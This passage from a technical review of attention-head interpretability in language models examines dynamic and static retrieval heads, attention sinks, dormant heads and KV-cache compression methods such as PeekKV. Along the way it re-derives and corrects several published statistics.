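But the importance of recognition heads can change even when the task stays the same. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", ablating the recognition heads had much less effect than with the original labels. The texts to classify were the same, so the change must have come from the labels. The heads stay important on some new tasks but not with every new set of labels, so their invariance is narrower than the term "task-invariant" implies.

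### Scores that remove shared heads

Some ways of scoring attention heads make it harder to detect heads that tasks share. *CASS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for combining models fine-tuned on different tasks into one. For each task, it keeps the changes that fine-tuning made to the most relevant attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and resets the others to their original values. This works best if different tasks need different parts of the model.

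Li and colleagues compared neurons, rather than attention heads, across four tasks in Qwen2.5-1.5B (coding, mathematics, following instructions and safety). They report near-zero Jaccard similarity between the tasks' top 20% of neurons in one feed-forward layer. This is hard to interpret, since random lists of that size would have a similarity of about 0.11. Either "near-zero" includes values around 0.1, or the tasks share fewer neurons than chance would predict.

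For heads, the method uses a different score. It first measures the average size $A_{h,t}$ of what head $h$ adds to the residual stream on task $t$. It then calculates how far this is above or below the head's average $\mu_h$ over all the tasks:

$$S_{h,t} = \frac{A_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method keeps the heads with the highest positive scores. Li and colleagues chose this score because many heads are active across all tasks, so ranking heads by the size of their contribution would not distinguish one task from another.

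The score removes shared heads by construction. Take five invented heads and two tasks, ignoring $\epsilon$:

| Head | Contribution to task 1 | Contribution to task 2 | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two heads that contribute most are A and B on task 1 and A and C on task 2. These lists share one of three heads, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. The two heads that rank highest by the new score are D and B on task 1 and E and C on task 2, so the similarity is zero. Head A is on neither of the new score's lists, although it contributes more than all the other heads combined on both tasks.

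With two tasks, the similarity is always zero, because no head can be above its own average on both. With four tasks, a head can be above its average on up to three, so some overlap is possible. But a high score on one task still lowers the head's scores on the others, which lowers the similarity expected by chance. If the contributions were random and normally distributed, the top 20% of heads for any two of four tasks would have a similarity of about 0.045 instead of 0.11.

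This makes the score useful for finding what distinguishes one task from another, but a low overlap between the resulting lists doesn't prove that the tasks use separate heads. Ranking heads by their contribution avoids this problem but can overstate how many heads the tasks share, because a head may write a large vector on every task without affecting the answers. Ablating head A on both tasks would show whether the model's answers depend on it, as long as no other head can take its place.

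## Does the set of active heads change while one answer is being written?

The comparisons so far treat a head as active or idle for a whole input. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, and a head could be active at one token and idle at the next. In *Deja Vu* (2023), researchers trying to speed up language models found that they could silence over 80% of heads for a given token by keeping only those with large outputs. This doesn't show whether the same heads stay active from one token to the next.

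Two studies seem to disagree about this. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (ACL 2026) reports that which heads copy from the input changes considerably from one token to the next. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) reports that a single token near the start of the answer shows which heads will matter for the rest of it.

### Scoring heads at every step

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* uses the copying rule of Wu and colleagues but applies it to each token separately, whereas the original retrieval score averages over tests. At each step, a head scores 1 if it copies the token being written from the needle, and 0 otherwise. The heads that score 1 are that step's dynamic retrieval heads. The static retrieval heads are those with the highest average scores, usually the top 20. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier of 36 letters, digits and hyphens, so it could not have been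 in any model's training data.

| Model | Heads active per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Heads active at least once | Jaccard similarity with static top 20 | Jaccard similarity between adjacent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 ± 7.69 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 ± 6.18 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 ± 10.43 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
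| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 ± 5.49 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 ± 7.09 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Far more heads copy at some point than at any one step. In Qwen3-8B, where Tang and colleagues saw a fixed core of heads across tasks, 36% of heads copied at least once, compared with 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also compared the active heads with longer static lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity fell from 0.35 for the top 20 to 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. They concluded that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool.

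### Most active heads do come from a fixed pool

That conclusion does not follow, because the sizes of the two sets limit their Jaccard similarity. Suppose 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100. The overlap is 13 and the union is 100, so the similarity is only 0.13, even though the list contains every active head. An appendix to the paper attributes the fall in similarity to the growth of the static list, but still presents the fall as evidence against a fixed pool.

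A better question is what share of the active heads the list contains. If $a$ active heads and a list of $k$ heads have $m$ heads in common, then

$$J = \frac{m}{a + k - m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{J\,(a+k)}{1+J}.$$

For the top 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's exact similarity is 0.1236, which gives $m = 0.1236 \times 112.97 / 1.1236 \approx 12.4$. About 12.4 of the 12.97 active heads are therefore on the list. The same calculation for all five models gives these estimates, which do not appear in the paper:

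| Model | Share of active heads in static top 20 | In top 50 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73% | 92% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 80% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 66% | 90% | 99% |

The estimates assume the standard definition of Jaccard similarity, since the appendices give no formula. They also use averages in an equation that is exact only for a single step, which makes the top-20 figures rough but hardly affects the top-100 figures. A union that includes a list of 100 heads has at least 100 members, so the overlap must average at least $100 \times J$. That is 12.36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B (95% of those active) and 18.0 in Qwen3-8B (89%).

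Nearly all the copying in Llama-3.1-8B therefore happens within a fixed tenth of its heads. A random list of 100 heads would contain only about 1.3 of those active at a typical step. At least 138 other heads also copy at some point, but on average each does so in fewer than one step in 200. The fixed tenth is still much larger than the usual top 20, and these figures cover only one copying task, so other tasks might use a different set of heads.

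The correction also changes the comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In both models, about two thirds of the active heads are in the static top 20. But at a typical step, about 63% of the top 20 copy in Qwen3, compared with 43% in Llama. Qwen3's top heads are therefore active more regularly by the copying rule. This fits the direction of the claim by Tang and colleagues, although theirs is about routing across tasks.

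The paper's entropy figures also suggest a pool larger than 20. Entropy measures how widely the copying is spread across heads, and $e$ raised to the entropy gives the number of equally active heads that would produce the same spread. This number is about 45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61 for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-2-13B it is 134, which can't be right if 99% of the activity falls within 100 heads. Either one of the published figures for that model is wrong or they come from different sets of runs.

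### Changes between adjacent steps

The similarity between adjacent steps has the same problem with set sizes. If Llama-3.1-8B always had 13 active heads, a similarity of 0.28 would mean that about 44% of them stayed active at the next step. But the number of active heads varies widely. If 5 heads are active at one step and 20 at the next, the similarity is at most 0.25, even if all 5 stay active. A low value can therefore come from heads replacing each other or from more heads becoming active.

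The all-or-nothing rule can also exaggerate the changes. A head that puts 0.45 of its attention on the right token and 0.44 on another counts as active, but a tiny shift toward the other token makes it count as idle. The paper illustrates the changes with a map of only the ten heads whose scores varied most during one answer.

### Masking heads at the step where they copy

To test whether the dynamic heads matter, the researchers masked them at each step:

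1. Run the model normally and discard the token it produces.
2. Find every head that met the copying rule for that token.
3. Mask those heads and run the model again to produce the token that goes into the answer.

Masking the dynamic heads in Llama-3.1-8B made it fail at almost every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of top static heads or random heads made it fail at only some of them.

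This comparison favours the dynamic heads, because the researchers choose them after seeing them point to the right token, and that information isn't available when a static list is made. Even the static top 20 contain only about 8.6 of the 13 active heads, so masking 13 static heads leaves at least four copying heads in place at a typical step. Bayram's masking test on OLMo-2-7B showed that a longer static list can do just as much damage.

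The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. If the identifier takes 20 tokens and masking gives each one an independent 10% chance of error, the model will get only about 12% of the answers right ($0.9^{20}$). A model that fails this test every time may therefore still have some ability to copy.

In a second experiment, the researchers masked a growing number of dynamic heads with a 5,000-token text and looked for heads that started copying only after the masking. Once they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the static top 20 heads started copying. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they masked 20 heads per step.

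They interpret this as evidence that static heads cannot replace dynamic ones. But masking 20 heads at a typical step in Llama-3.1-8B would remove every head that was copying, so the final failure is not surprising. The count of replacement heads for each answer also comes from the single step at which the largest number of static heads replaced masked ones. Still, the experiment shows that some idle heads can copy when other heads are missing. A head's inactivity at one step may therefore depend on what the other heads are doing as well as on the token.

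### Do hidden states predict the active heads?

The researchers next tried to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the vector's entries and the weighted sum of the head scores that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlation was 0.966 for head scores from the same step, 0.931 for those from the next step and 0.915 for those from the step after that.

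They also trained a small network to predict which heads would score 1 at the current step. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which is twice the number of correctly predicted heads divided by the number of predicted heads plus the number of active heads. The network reached 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. Based on the overlaps estimated above, always guessing the static top 20 would give about 0.52 and 0.63. The hidden state therefore contains information about which heads are active at a particular step, beyond which heads copy often in general.

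The correlations are weak evidence of internal planning, though the paper describes them as a sign of it. The final hidden state comes from the last layer, after the heads have run for that step. Some of the correlations do involve heads at later steps, but these might have a simple explanation. A model halfway through copying an identifier will almost certainly copy the next token too, so a signal for "still copying" would be enough to produce a high correlation with heads that are active together.

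### Multi-hop questions

Copying is a narrow form of retrieval, so the researchers repeated their tests on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Here they scored a head by the share of its attention that goes to the supporting facts:

$$S(h,t) = \frac{\text{attention to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention to the whole text, without the attention sink and the most recent tokens}}.$$

A head can score highly on this measure even if it puts little attention on the text. If it puts 98% of its attention on the sink, 1% on the supporting facts and 1% elsewhere in the text, its score is 0.5.

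Masking the dynamic heads again did more damage than masking static or random heads. A trained network predicted the scores fairly well from the hidden state, explaining 81% of their variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 72% in Qwen3-8B. The direct evidence that the heads change is more limited than for the needle test: a map of the ten most variable heads during one answer, with no counts of active heads or measures of similarity between steps.

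### Choosing heads for a retrieval system

The researchers also tested whether it helps to choose heads anew at each step. They adapted DRAGIN, a system that lets a model look up information while it is writing. The model could not see the text at first. When the system judged that a draft was likely to contain an invented claim, it used five heads to find relevant parts of the text, revealed those parts and let the model rewrite the passage. The dynamic version chose the five heads with the trained network, while the static version always used the same five. The scores are shares of HotpotQA answers that matched the correct answer exactly:

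| Model | Dynamic heads | Static heads | Fixed random heads | No access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.456 | 0.398 | 0.272 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.384 | 0.428 | 0.226 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.286 | 0.278 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.202 | 0.186 | 0.086 | 0.172 |

Dynamic selection did clearly better in Llama-3.1-8B and clearly worse in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers suggest that each head in the smaller model may have to do several jobs, but they did not test this. The other differences are small. All the scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that the test had 500 questions. If so, the advantage in Qwen3-8B amounts to four questions.

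The result for Llama-3.1-8B also depends on using exactly five heads. With ten heads, dynamic selection scored 0.286 and static selection 0.280, and with 20 heads they scored 0.292 and 0.282. Random heads scored between 0.274 and 0.280 in these conditions, so neither method was much better than chance. The researchers think this happens because a longer list forces the system to use heads that are not retrieving at that step.

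### From reading the prompt to writing the answer

Go and Park wanted to reduce the memory that a model needs for long texts. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and a compression method discards some of them. If certain heads matter more for an answer, the method can keep more tokens for them, but it has to identify those heads early.

They scored each head by its largest attention weight on any one token of the prompt, ignoring the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They added up each head's scores over the whole answer to get a reference ranking, and checked how well the scores at a single answer token predicted it.

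The average rank correlation with the reference was 0.58 at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 one step later, at the first token of the answer. The leading heads therefore shift when the model goes from processing the prompt to generating the answer.

On programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, by contrast, the correlation at the first token of the answer was only 0.41. Code usually begins with tokens that only set up its form, such as the word "import". About five of these came before the first token with real content, where the correlation rose to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the changes reported in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* occur mostly at the start of the answer and at such format tokens, while the active heads stay stable across content tokens.

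Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeferKV*, found a similar jump in the tokens that heads attend to. Using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared each head's attention at individual positions with its average attention from the ninth step of the answer onwards. The similarity rose by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the last prompt token and the first generated token, the largest gain of any single step. Over the next seven steps, it rose by an average of 0.009 per step, or about 0.063 in total, so the gradual change was as large as the jump. Some gradual rise is expected because those steps are closer to the part of the answer used for comparison.

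### Can the ranking be stable while the heads change?

The evidence for stability across content tokens is weaker than Go and Park suggest. They compare the head ranking at one token with the ranking for the whole answer, which includes that token, and this overlap raises the correlation when answers are short. They also don't compare each token with the next.

Rank correlation also barely changes when the leading heads change order. If the top 10% of heads were randomly shuffled among themselves while the other 90% kept their order, the usual rank correlation (Spearman's) would still be about 0.999, because heads within the top tenth can move only a short distance in the full ranking.

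Format tokens can't explain most of the changes in the needle test either. The answers are mainly a random identifier, and under Go and Park's rules everything in the identifier except the hyphens is content.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. For example, a hypothetical head might put 0.6 of its attention on one token of the needle at each step. At steps 1 and 3 this is the token being written, and at steps 2 and 4 it is a neighbouring one. The head's copying scores are then 1, 0, 1 and 0, but Go and Park's score is 0.6 at every step because the head is always focused on the needle.

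Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, provide evidence that a fixed group of heads can keep finding the right text as an answer progresses. In their test, a model must follow a path through a long list of connections, so the relevant connection changes at every step. They used query-focused heads that earlier researchers had selected on ordinary web questions. In Qwen3-8B, the heads' combined attention ranked the correct next connection among the top 5% in most cases, even in texts so long that the model chose correctly only about 20% of the time.

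Ye and colleagues then used 16 of these heads to strengthen the whole model's attention to the tokens they picked out. With 16,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-8B's score on the path test rose from 19 to 33. It reached only 20 with random heads, and 23 when the query-focused heads picked out tokens only once. Most of the gain therefore came from updating the tokens during the answer, which the method did with a fixed list of heads. Because it averages attention over the group, individual heads could still have become active or inactive along the way.

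Some heads may consistently shift their attention more than others, whatever the text. In *CateKV*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated consistent heads, which attend to the same few tokens from the end of the prompt through the answer, from adaptive heads, whose attention keeps moving. They classified the heads on each of 200 Wikipedia passages, and every classification overlapped with the overall one by more than 80%. They labelled 30% of heads as adaptive, so if the overlap counts both kinds of head, random labels in the same proportions would agree for about 58% of heads. They classified the heads from the last tokens of the prompt, so the overlap does not directly test whether a head behaves the same way throughout an answer.

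### Compressing memory with one look at the answer

PeekKV, Go and Park's compression method, tests in practice whether one token is enough. The model starts its answer with its full memory, and PeekKV scores the heads at the first content token. It then gives more memory to higher-scoring groups of heads, and within each group it keeps the tokens whose removal would change the output most.

The table compares it with AdaKV, which rates heads from their attention to the prompt, and with two methods that rate heads in advance, HeadKV and a version of HeadKV with better token selection. The compressed memory was 10% of the full size for RULER, 1.5% for LongBench, 20% for BFCL and 40% for HumanEval. BFCL tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

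| Model and test | Full memory | AdaKV | HeadKV | Improved HeadKV | PeekKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 93.9 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 50.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL | 77.7 | 53.7 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 69.5 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RULER | 85.8 | 61.9 | 67.1 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
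| Mistral-7B, LongBench | 43.0 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Mistral-7B, BFCL | 63.0 | 3.3 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 42.1 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |

PeekKV had the highest score of the compressed versions in six of the eight comparisons. HeadKV, which rates heads in advance, beat AdaKV, which rates them from the prompt, in seven. So ratings based on the current input can be worse than general ones if they are made at the wrong time.

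These methods also choose tokens differently, so Go and Park replaced parts of PeekKV one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing tokens based on the prompt instead of the first content token lowered the RULER score from 89.9 to 89.3. Rating the heads based on the prompt as well lowered it to 78.7. On HumanEval, the same two changes lowered the score from 72.0 to 66.5 and then 62.2. The timing of the head ratings clearly mattered on RULER. The HumanEval result is less certain because the last drop is about seven of 164 problems in a single run.

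One result shows that the rank correlations reveal little about performance. On RULER, the first token of the answer and the first content token predicted the ranking of heads almost equally well. But with 3% of the memory, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.0 when PeekKV used the first token and 81.1 when it used the first content token. The two choices must lead PeekKV to select different tokens or to rate the few most important heads differently.

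Looking at a second content token raised the score by another 6.2 points, almost entirely on word-counting tasks and one difficult needle test. Go and Park attribute this gain to better coverage of the text, since a single look found the right passage but missed the ends of longer words and phrases. They also found that the ranking of heads changes from one RULER input to the next, so each input needs a new look even if one is enough for a whole answer.

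## Why is a head idle on some inputs and busy on others?

A head's matrices don't change after training, so if a head matters for one RULER input but not the next, the inputs must account for the difference. The attention sink explains much of this. It is a token with a near-zero value vector that absorbs surplus attention, so a head that puts almost all its weight there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

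### The same head, idle and active

A hypothetical head can attend to three tokens: the sink at the start of the text, "Paris" and "visited". Its score for each token is the query-key match before softmax.

| Token | Value vector | Score when idle | Weight when idle | Score when active | Weight when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | (0.1, 0) | 6 | 0.991 | 6 | 0.047 |
| "Paris" | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.007 | 9 | 0.952 |
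| "visited" | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.0001 |

In the idle case, the head's output is about (0.12, 0.00). In the active case, it is about (2.86, 0.00), which is 24 times as long. The only change is the score for "Paris", which rises because the current token has a different query. The sink's score works as a threshold, since "Paris" needs a score of 6 to get as much weight as the sink.

Without a sink, the idle head would have to divide its attention between "Paris" and "visited", with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It would then write a vector of length 2.26 even though neither token was relevant.

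### A head that acts only on trigger tokens

Earlier researchers had suggested that models dump surplus attention on uninformative tokens. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) developed this into an account of how heads switch on and off. They call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little.

The first experiment used a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on artificial text made from 64 characters. After most characters, the next one was chosen at random, with probabilities based on how often pairs of characters appear in Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger, so "ht" was followed by "h".

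The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and everywhere else to the start token, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing parts of the model showed that the head did the copying and little else. Zeroing the head's output made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but left the other predictions intact. Zeroing the feed-forward layer instead reduced the other predictions to near chance, while those after triggers stayed much better than chance.

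Guo and colleagues argue that a head becomes dormant in a context when the model can already predict the next token without it and adding the value vector of any ordinary token would make the prediction worse. In a simplified version of their model, the attention sink forms through a feedback loop. While the start token's value vector is small, training increases the attention that token receives, and as that attention grows, training shrinks the value vector further. As this explanation predicts, the sink did not form when the researchers replaced softmax with a function that lets every attention weight be zero.

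They also found a clear example in a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 put most of its attention on the sink when the model read Wikipedia articles, but not when it read computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on how well it predicted Wikipedia text.

This is how a head can perform a fixed operation but be active much more often on one kind of text than another. Guo and colleagues report similar behaviour in many other heads. They chose this one because it was easy to interpret, though, so it may be unusually clear-cut. Comparing code with prose doesn't show what activates the head. If it responds to brackets or indentation, for example, it might also activate on a Wikipedia page that contains them.

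### When attention to a sink is not idleness

A head that attends to a sink is idle only if the sink's value vector is small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of sinks that look the same on a map of attention weights. In an adaptive NOP, named after the computer instruction for "no operation", the sink's value vector is near zero and the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, and the head adds it to every token that attends to the sink.

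An adaptive NOP requires a near-zero value and a way to send only the right queries to it. The first condition follows from the arithmetic of attention. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink, its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The length of the sink's value vector $v_s$ then satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

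If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output has a length of at most 0.1, and its value vectors have lengths of at most 3, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.26.

To study the second condition, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to either output zero for a token or reproduce it, depending on whether the token's vector pointed towards or away from a fixed direction. A head that was always idle would have failed this task. The trained head learned a sink with a near-zero value. The product of its query and key matrices developed one dominant direction, which is consistent with a learned signal for when to attend to the sink.

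They then tested sinks in pretrained image models. Zeroing the value of a NOP-like sink barely changed the model's final representations, while replacing that value with an ordinary token's changed them much more. Zeroing the value of a broadcast-like sink also caused a large change, so those heads were contributing to the representations.

These tests do not show how common each use is in language models. In the image models, every token can attend to every other, so a sink can gather information from the whole image. The first token in a language model can attend only to itself, so it cannot gather information from the rest of the text, but it could still supply a constant vector that later layers depend on. This may happen in some of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found by ablation.

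### How many heads are inactive on a given input?

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compares several definitions of inactivity. The researchers used six measures:

- the average attention to the first token, where a high value suggests inactivity
- the average entropy of the attention weights, where a low value means that the head attends to only a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
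- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output across all tokens

For the four measures of length, a low value suggests inactivity. The researchers also divided each measure by its average across the heads in the same layer, for 12 measures in total. For each measure, they zeroed the heads that counted as inactive and tested the models on MMLU. They selected the heads separately for each input, so a head could be zeroed for one question but not the next.

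The table shows the largest share of heads, in per cent, that they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

| Model | Using first-token attention | Using the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 |

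The comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token attention, because the last column uses whichever of the other 11 measures did best for each model on the same test. But one measure, the average length of a head's output vector relative to the rest of its layer, ranked first for eight of the 14 models and in the top three for 13, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. MMLU's multiple-choice format may still hide damage to longer answers.

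Measuring how much a head attends to the first token can miss inactive heads, because a head can also be idle when it attends to several tokens with small value vectors or to a sink elsewhere in the text. Guo and colleagues found that a full stop served as a second sink in OLMo-7B. The measure can also count an active head as inactive if the first token's value vector is not small or if the head's remaining attention still produces a large output.

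The choice of measure can make inactivity look more dependent on the task than it is. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers set each threshold so that 15% of heads counted as inactive. On MMLU, a head qualified with an average of only 7.7% of its attention on the first token, hardly enough to call it a sink. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the threshold was 26.5%. The heads counted as inactive were also concentrated in different layers, making up over 60% of layer 23 on MMLU and over half of layer 3 on PIQA.

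With relative output length, the thresholds were nearly the same on both tests and on a third, and so was the share of inactive heads in each layer. A measure based on attention alone can therefore suggest a large shift between tasks where a measure of output shows little change. The inactive heads may still have differed between tests, because different heads in a layer could produce the same share.

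### Sinks as a selection among heads

Sinks also allow a model to select heads separately at each token. If the sink's value vector is zero, a head's output is

$$o_t = (1-a_{t,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde a_{t,j}\,v_j ,$$

where $a_{t,\text{sink}}$ is the attention to the sink and $\tilde a_{t,j}$ are the other attention weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor $1-a_{t,\text{sink}}$ works like a gate. In the worked example, it is 0.009 when the head is idle and 0.953 when it is active.

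*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares this to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router activates only some parts of a layer for each token. Attention sinks need no separate router because each head's own attention scores determine its gate.

The researchers measured a head's activity as its average gate value over all tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and two newer models, some heads had high averages and many had very low ones, a pattern they call head collapse. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model, mapped the activity of the heads in one layer on several datasets, and found that the same few heads were the most active on every dataset.

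This may only appear to contradict the Llama 2 head that was active on code and dormant on Wikipedia, because an average over tokens can hide brief activity. A head with a gate of 0.9 on 2% of tokens and 0.05 on the rest has an average of 0.067, the same as a head whose gate is always 0.067. The first head may be essential on those few tokens, as an induction head might be in a text with little repetition. A consistently low average across datasets therefore doesn't show that a head contributes little to all of them.

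The paper cites the study of inactive heads as evidence that a fixed set of heads contributes, but the study doesn't support this conclusion because its researchers chose which heads to zero separately for each input. In models with ordinary attention, the average gate is also exactly 1 minus the average attention to the first token, so it has the same weaknesses as that study's first-token measure.

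The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. Their measure accounts for only one sink, but punctuation and other tokens may also act as sinks. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter in its attention, yet its first token still receives substantial attention. They suggest finding tokens that combine high attention with short value vectors, and subtracting the attention to all of them.

The gate can also depend on text length. Suppose the sink in the worked example has a score of 6 and the text contains 1,000 irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 each. Together those tokens would receive 71% of the attention, so the head would look active. Its output might still be small if their value vectors largely cancelled out. Trained models may avoid this problem by giving irrelevant tokens much lower scores, but researchers comparing tasks with very different text lengths should check for it.

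### Predictable heads and context-dependent heads

The size of a head's output shows how much the head is writing, but not whether the output depends on the particular context. Adler and colleagues measure this dependence by predicting the head's output using only which vocabulary entries, or token types, are present. "October" is one type, wherever it occurs.

They first ran each model on 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text. For every pair of common token types, they calculated how much attention one type gives the other on average when both are present. They also calculated each type's average value vector $\mu_k$. For a new context, they rescale the average attention weights of the types present to sum to 1, which gives weights $\hat A_k$. The predicted output $\hat z$ and the head's mean-field deviation $D$ are

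$$\hat z = \sum_k \hat A_k\,\mu_k, \qquad D = 1-\cos(z,\hat z),$$

where $z$ is the head's actual output. The deviation is 0 if the output points in the predicted direction and 1 if it is at right angles to it. The prediction ignores the order of the tokens, so it can't anticipate a response to a particular sequence.

Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how far each head's outputs, averaged over many contexts, deviated from the predictions. The 20 heads with the largest deviations included three induction heads, five name movers and five heads that carry information about position. Another four seemed to move content specific to the context, such as the topic of a document. Near the bottom of the ranking were four previous-token heads and four duplicate-token heads, which attend to tokens of the same type as the current one.

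A low rank means that a head's average output is predictable from token types, but the head may still use the context. The method predicts a previous-token head badly in any single context, because the head attends to one token while the prediction spreads attention over all the tokens present. These errors cancel out across many contexts.

Previous-token heads behave predictably, but they are still active in supplying information that induction heads need. Adler and colleagues suggest a general pattern in which early heads apply the same rule at every position and later heads use the results only when they are relevant to the context. If so, a task-invariant head and a context-dependent one can be parts of the same mechanism. This remains a hypothesis because it is based on a few well-studied groups of heads in GPT-2.

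A large deviation doesn't prove that a head is active either. The measure compares only the directions of the two vectors, so a dormant head can have a large deviation if it writes a tiny vector in an unexpected direction.

Adler and colleagues also used deviation to choose ten heads for each of six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. They compared these with heads chosen by patching, which involved copying head activity from correct examples into examples with the wrong labels and picking the heads that best restored the right answer. The two lists shared only two or three heads per task. Patching ranked the same head first on all six tasks, while the heads chosen by deviation varied more between tasks.

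Neither list was consistently better. When the researchers added the chosen heads' combined output to a prompt without examples, the model gave the right capital city 91% of the time with the heads chosen by patching and 1% with those chosen by deviation. When the task was translating English words into French, it was right 0% of the time with the patching heads and 38% with the deviation heads. The method researchers use to find the most important heads therefore partly determines whether tasks seem to share them.

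### Why would model families differ?

Sinks explain how a head can be active on some inputs and idle on others without changing its function, but not why Tang and colleagues found universally active heads in Qwen3-8B and none in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have ordinary softmax attention, so heads in either can use the first token as a sink. The difference would have to come from what activates their heads, which depends on training.

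There is some evidence that training can change how much head activity depends on the data, even between models of the same design. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes a second version of its 2-billion-parameter model, trained with a penalty for unequal activity among the heads in a layer. Activity became more even, and the most active heads now varied with the dataset. Neither Alibaba nor Meta is known to have used such a penalty, so this result shows only that training can produce such a difference.

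Adler and colleagues found that heads become sensitive to context during training. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they replaced every head's output with the mean-field prediction for common token types. For roughly the first 100 training steps, this barely affected the models' predictions. It began to make predictions worse at around step 128 in all three models, and the effect grew sharply as induction heads formed. Differences in training data could plausibly change which heads become sensitive to context, but the researchers did not test this.

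Comparisons between model families also don't establish whether the same heads are idle on every task, because they measure only how many heads have each level of attention to the first token. The study of inactive heads found that this distribution was similar among models of the same family, although Qwen2.5-14B resembled the Llama models more than the other Qwen models. Further training for chat hardly changed the distributions.

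The routing heatmaps don't show whether a head is dormant either, because a router may assign sparse attention both to dormant heads and to busy heads that read only nearby tokens. One could distinguish the two cases in both models by measuring the length of each head's output vector on every task and ablating the head on the tasks where that vector is long.

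## Does a fixed choice of heads work as well as a choice made for each input?

Methods that save memory or computation on long texts offer a practical test of whether the same heads matter in every task. They let some heads attend to the whole text and restrict the others to part of it. If the same heads need the whole text in every task, a list made once should work about as well as a new choice for each input. RTPurbo relies on this when it chooses heads from a single long sequence. A fixed list should lose accuracy on some tasks if the important heads change with the task. Elastic Attention's router is meant to solve this problem.

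### Why a fixed list can work even if heads change

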